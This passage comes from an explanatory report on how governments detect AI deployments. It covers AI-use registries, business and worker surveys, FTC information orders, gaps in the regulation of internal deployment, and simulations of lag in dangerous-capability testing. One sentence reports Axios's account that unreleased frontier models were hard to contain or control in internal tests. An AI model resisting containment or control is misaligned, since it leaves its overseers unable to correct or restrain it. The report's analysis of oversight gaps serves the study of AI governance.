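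California will try a similar rule anyway, starting in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) describes the law, signed on 30 September, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The state will publish quarterly summaries.

New York's legislature has passed a bill that comes closer to a registry of private AI use. Companies that operate in the state and have more than 50 employees or a stock market listing would report by 1 March each year on what they use AI for, how often and for how long they use it, how people oversee it, and how it affects jobs. Companies that broke the rules would have 90 days to correct the problem before facing fines of up to $500 a day, according to 林 (2026), in *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*. If the reports cover the previous calendar year, the labour department would learn of a new system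 after about eight months on average. The public would see only a combined report, so it would not learn of any particular company's system sooner. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) records the sponsors' campaign for the governor to sign the bill. The governor had not signed it by 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

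### Costs, secrets and unread lists

Registering every use of AI would take a lot of work. The median large international bank in the 2024 British survey reported 49 uses. If each entry took five hours a year, which is a guess, that bank would need 245 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. A bank can spare that time, but it would be harder to justify making a small shop describe the AI features in its till, website and accounting software. To reduce the work, OMB lets agencies report common products in bulk, and New York's bill leaves out most small firms. It would be better to exempt uses that affect nobody outside the organisation, such as summarising meetings, because a small landlord's tenant-screening tool can do more harm than a large bank's note-taking tool.

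Companies also object that a registry would expose trade secrets. This objection is fair for fields that describe how a model works or which signals trigger a fraud check, but much weaker for an entry that gives only a system's purpose and start date. A public entry listing Rite Aid's use of facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters since October 2012 would have given its competitors very little, and its customers would have known about the cameras almost eight years sooner. A government can separate the two kinds of information, as China does by having a full filing for the regulator and a summary for the public.

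A short entry can be too vague to be useful, though. Amazon could have registered Project Nessie with the same vague description it gave on its blog in 2018. The form should ask which decisions a system makes or influences, with options such as prices, hiring, dismissals and refused claims. If a company left "prices" unticked for a system that influenced them, it would have made a false statement that a regulator could punish.

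Vague definitions do the most damage. Britain's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* calls "algorithmic tool" a "deliberately broad term" for anything that uses complex algorithms to solve a specific problem. A broad definition produces some uninteresting entries, but New York City's narrow one lets employers avoid the law by changing how they describe their decisions. Requiring every employer above a certain size to answer a yes-or-no question would remove most of the ambiguity that Wright and colleagues found, because a missing answer would itself be a violation. The layoff checkbox shows that a "no" is worth little if nobody checks it, so the question should concern something an inspector can verify, such as whether software ranks applicants.

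Another complaint is that nobody reads these lists, but a registry doesn't need many readers to shorten the detection lag. Dutch senators doubted that citizens would find the Algorithm Register, and the students in New York often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their AI use since February 2025, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or contain little information. However, a few reporters read Homeland Security's list, and many more people read their articles. The reporters could do this because the whole list was in one place, whereas New York City's audits are scattered across employers' websites.

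The evidence supports a central public list where deployers register before a pilot begins, giving the start date and plainly stating which decisions are affected. It supports outside checks even more strongly, because the Dutch and New York audits both found large gaps that the registries and their enforcers had not revealed. These checks could be small. For example, if an inspector visited 50 randomly chosen employers and found 40 hiring tools, 12 of them registered, estimated coverage would be about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few employers own most of the tools.

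There is less evidence on how much such a registry would shorten the delay. Nobody appears to have compared how long systems went unnoticed before and after a registry opened, and that comparison would be hard to make for registries that did not record when each system started.

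## What governments know about AI use

To learn which AI systems are in use, where, and with what effects, a government without a complete registry has to rely on surveys, legal demands for documents and whatever AI developers choose to reveal. In the United States, surveys can show within weeks how many businesses use AI, but they don't identify the systems those businesses use. Officials know least about the models that AI developers use only inside their own companies.

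### A survey every two weeks

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers businesses with employees, except farms. The Bureau splits its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). The groups take turns, each answering every 12 weeks for a year, so the Bureau can publish new figures every two weeks. In late 2025, each round brought in about 20,000 responses, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). That is roughly a tenth of the businesses asked.

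From September 2023, the survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to answer customers' emails could reasonably have said no.

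In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and by the end of the year about 18% of firms said yes. Allen found that the change raised reported use among manufacturers by 7.5 percentage points, from about 5% to 12%. Reported use in professional services, which include law and consulting, rose from about 23% to 33%, a much smaller proportional increase. Many manufacturers had presumably been using AI in the office and not on the production line. A chart that joined the old and new figures would show a sharp rise in late 2025, mostly because the question changed.

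*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's analysis of the survey, in which the latest share of businesses using AI is 25.0%, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. The share was 19.8% in early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The current share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

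More detailed information takes longer to arrive. The Census Bureau asked extra questions about AI from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, and the answers were available by 7 May, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). By then, the answers were 88 to 171 days old. A separate yearly survey is slower still. In September 2025, the Census Bureau (2025) reported that adopting AI and other technology had not changed the number of workers businesses employed, but the data were from 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, so the finding provides almost no information about generative AI.

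The Census Bureau also wants to ask about generative AI and AI's effect on staffing in every round of its business survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). Even with those questions, the survey would not reveal particular deployments. A drugstore chain that scanned its customers' faces would give the same "yes" when asked whether it uses AI as one that used a chatbot to write adverts. US law bars the Bureau from passing a company's answers to a regulator.

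### Why 25% and 53% can both be right

The polling company Gallup surveys workers instead of businesses. In August 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is more than twice the Census figure.

As with the British finance surveys, part of the gap comes from firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56% of workers and are the most likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. If that ratio still holds, the 25% of businesses that use AI today account for about 44% of employment.

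The two surveys also cover different periods. An employee who uses a chatbot four times a year, at random, has only about a one in seven chance of using it in a particular two-week period. Gallup would count this person as a user, but the employer could usually tell the Census Bureau truthfully that nobody had used AI in the past two weeks. Only 32% of employees told Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a week, which is well below the 44% and so consistent with it.

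The person who fills in the Census form may also not know whether colleagues use AI. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used it. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that one in five workers could not tell Gallup whether their organisation had integrated AI tools. In August 2026, 49% said it had, and at least 4% of employees used AI without saying that their employer had adopted it. Some of them may be using shadow AI. Allen doubts that shadow AI still accounts for much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high rates of use.

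Four figures from late 2025 show how much depends on what a survey counts:

| Source | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% | Share of employment at those firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% | Share of the workforce at firms where executives report using AI |

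The last figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which asked 1,032 executives about AI. Allen thinks the figures probably differ mainly because the surveys sample and count different things, such as firms or workers. But weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Differences in the questions and in who answered them probably explain much of the rest. The Atlanta survey listed seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, so an executive could say yes because the firm used a robot arm or an old forecasting model. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use.

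### Ordering companies to answer

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The agency used this power for its study of personalised pricing, which it announced on 23 July 2024 after a unanimous vote (Schneider, 2024, *FTC to Study “Surveillance Pricing”*).

FTC staff published their first findings on 17 January 2025, 178 days after the agency sent orders to eight companies. The findings drew on documents from six of them. Those six had as many as 250 clients, from grocers to clothing chains, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. No survey of retailers had revealed this. The agency is not allowed to disclose trade secrets, so the report gave only hypothetical examples, such as a new parent who sees higher prices for baby products, and shoppers could not learn from it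 whether their own supermarket was a client.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the commissioners, objected to publishing so soon, arguing in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that staff had seen only "a couple months of productions" and that the outgoing Democratic majority wanted a press release before President Trump took office. The staff's own summary called its findings "initial observations", which supports his objection about haste. However, he became chairman days later and, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, closed the public comment period more than two months early, even though more comments could have helped address a lack of evidence.

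The study also shows that an agency with strong powers can question the wrong companies. Instacart ran price tests throughout those 178 days but was not among the eight companies the FTC questioned, and volunteers exposed the tests almost a year after the FTC's report.

In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). This is an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, unlike the pricing study. The FTC can learn a great deal about the companies it investigates, but it first needs a reason to investigate them.

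### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment is an AI developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. The model may write code, run experiments or help design its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be riskier than public use. Unlike the public version, the versions used internally often comply with any request and may be allowed to read the company's code or start training runs.

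Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress, and found three gaps.

It is often unclear which internal uses of AI these laws cover. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules can't stop purely internal use. California and New York cover internal use, and require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a model that 20 engineers try for a month might or might not qualify. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption, but this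 interpretation is untested.

Developers assess models at fixed moments, but they can change an internal model every day because no customer needs a stable version. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. In both the EU and the two states, developers largely decide which changes are large enough.

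A regulator that doesn't know a model exists can't ask for documents about it. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but only from companies they already know to ask. New York will make large developers register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. In the EU, developers must submit a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

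California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers don't have to include the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper point out that the law gives officials no independent way to verify the summaries. New York's law has a similar reporting requirement.

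Quarterly summaries can also arrive after the public knows about a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Fortune had already revealed its existence in late March, about a month after internal use began, because Anthropic accidentally left draft material where outsiders could read it. If developers start using models at random times and file a summary on the last day of each quarter, the average wait is about 46 days. The summaries are therefore most useful for models that a company keeps to itself for longer.

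On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the companies keep such models internal, they might never make a public announcement like the one that ended the lag for Mythos Preview.

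Kwon and Casper write that internal deployment produces none of the outside signals that public products do, such as user reports and press coverage. The Axios story suggests this is a little too strong, because employees sometimes talk to reporters. But officials can't use a reporter's account of employees' fears to determine what a model can do or what access it has.

Developers could supply much better information, because they already collect it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI published these numbers on 18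 November, when they were at most seven weeks old, newer than the Census Bureau's detailed AI data. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish, and it could stop at any time. A law requiring the company to report a few such figures every month would add little work.

### Cryptography: governments heard first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that they had told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

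Officials had known for at least three days and possibly much longer, since no one has published the date on which the companies told the government. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, presumably because of these findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public therefore learned that there was a problem before it learned how AI was involved. By 3 December a Fortune headline was linking the warning to Anthropic and Bitcoin.

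The delay in public awareness had a benefit in this case. Anyone who knew the methods could have attacked systems that still relied on the weak algorithms, so it made sense to give defenders time. The same argument would not justify secrecy about Rite Aid's cameras, because customers who knew about them could have protected themselves without endangering anyone else.

The US government depended on two companies to find the weaknesses, recognise their significance and report them. If only one developer had found them and kept quiet, a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks might not have mentioned them. Governments that neither the companies nor the US briefed had to wait as long as the public did.

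### When a test is too cheap to give a warning

Governments and companies also test AI models for dangerous abilities, but these tests can give a late warning even when nobody hides anything. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated how much later tests detect a dangerous ability when testers can't afford the hardest tasks. This lag starts when a model gains the ability, not when a company deploys the model.

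In Bova's model, a task's difficulty is how long a person needs to complete it, and an AI system's ability is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Based on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the model assumes that this length doubles about every seven months. It also assumes that doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of testing a system on it, an estimate drawn from METR's data. A full test in the model covers every difficulty from tasks the system gets right 90% of the time to those it gets right only 10% of the time, and testers with less money drop the hardest tasks first.

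The hardest tasks account for most of the cost. If x is the base-2 logarithm of a task's length, its cost is proportional to 2^x, and a full test from difficulty b to difficulty u costs an amount proportional to 2^u − 2^b. With half the money, the new upper limit v satisfies:

2^v − 2^b = (2^u − 2^b) / 2

When u is much larger than b, v is close to u − 1. Halving the budget therefore removes only about the last doubling in task length, and cutting it to an eighth removes about the last three.

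At three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, Bova repeatedly drew random tasks and simulated whether the AI model of that date would solve them. He then checked when two scoring methods would show that models had crossed a danger threshold, set at tasks that take a person 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours.

One way to test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is to add up its success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. Bova considers this close to current practice, but it can fail when testers drop the hardest tasks. In an invented example, a test has three levels, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model at the danger threshold passes 90%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at those levels. Its score is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.2, so testers set the alarm at 2.2. The next year they can't afford the hardest level. The same model now scores 1.9, and a better model would have to pass, say, 96% and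 63% of the tasks at the remaining levels to set off the alarm. If testers lose the middle level too, the highest possible score is 1 and the alarm can never go off. In Bova's simulations, tight budgets delayed detection in this way and made testers more likely to miss the crossing entirely.

The other method, which METR uses, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures and estimates where the success rate falls to 50%. This method can extend the curve beyond the tasks in the test. In the simulations, it detected the crossing at about the right time even on a much smaller budget. Bova recommends that testers use it more widely.

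The simulation favours that method because Bova generated the successes and failures from a logistic curve. Real models may do well on tasks of up to a day and then fail at longer ones for a new reason, which a curve fitted to the short tasks would miss. The paper also defines the lag as the median delay among runs in which detection happens. This excludes runs in which testers have not detected the crossing by 2030, so the measure understates the delays, much as the table of discovered deployments does by missing long lags.

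In an earlier and more abstract model, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), the average lag was 1.5 time steps in the scenario with weaker testing and 0.5 in the one with better testing. The 1.5 average excludes the almost 10% of cases in which testers missed the crossing entirely.

A government testing body with an ample budget and the best scoring method could still get no warning about a model that its developer uses only internally, because its testers would never see it.

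### Whether governments should monitor AI continuously

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argue that governments should permanently measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Their main reason is that laws take years to write, and by the time officials notice a problem and commission a study of it, the technology has changed. A team that already collects data could identify a harmful deployment or a new ability sooner. Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with small pilot projects, which would show which measurements are useful before a government pays for a large programme.

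*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes more specifically that governments combine data on where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. Each kind is of limited use alone. Suppose applicants file 400 complaints about a hiring tool that screened two million people, and 100 about another that screened 100,000. The second tool has five times as many complaints per applicant, but an incident database alone would make the first look worse, because it lacks the suppliers' figures on how many people each tool screened.

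Surveys of AI use take little of businesses' time. The Census Bureau says its survey takes a business about nine minutes. With 20,000 responses every two weeks, that comes to about 78,000 hours a year across the economy, or the working time of roughly 40 people, and most of the questions aren't about AI. Detailed monitoring of individual systems would cost far more. A government could limit that cost by requiring frequent reports only from the few companies that develop the most powerful models and from deployers whose systems affect many people.

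Confidentiality is a harder problem. Companies will be less frank if competitors might see their answers, and a government office that holds details of every developer's internal models would attract spies. But under strict secrecy, the people affected learn nothing they can act on, as the FTC's pricing study showed. As with registries, a government could publish a short summary that includes, for example, which companies have reported and how many internal models they use.

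Governments may also lack the staff to use the information they collect. California's quarterly summaries go to an emergency services office, which needs people who can tell a thorough risk assessment from an empty one. Political support can also disappear, as it did for the pricing study after a change of administration. Supporters of a monitoring programme would therefore want a legislature to require the reports and fund them, so that new agency heads could not end the programme on their own.

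Some researchers would put more effort into coping with harm than into spotting it early. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities, which would give institutions some time to prepare. Resilience has the advantage of working even against systems that nobody has discovered. If every customer can appeal to a person when an insurer refuses a claim, the owner of the leaking roof in the earlier example has a remedy on day 98, whether or not anyone knows about the software.

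The cryptography case supports both views. The newer standards existed before Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses, so networks had something safe to switch to. Monitoring could not have replaced that preparation. But many organisations had not switched, and even the two companies moved their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027 only after the discovery.

Resilience also works less well when victims don't know they have lost anything. A right of appeal would not have helped the shoppers who allegedly overpaid because of Project Nessie, since nobody had refused them anything.
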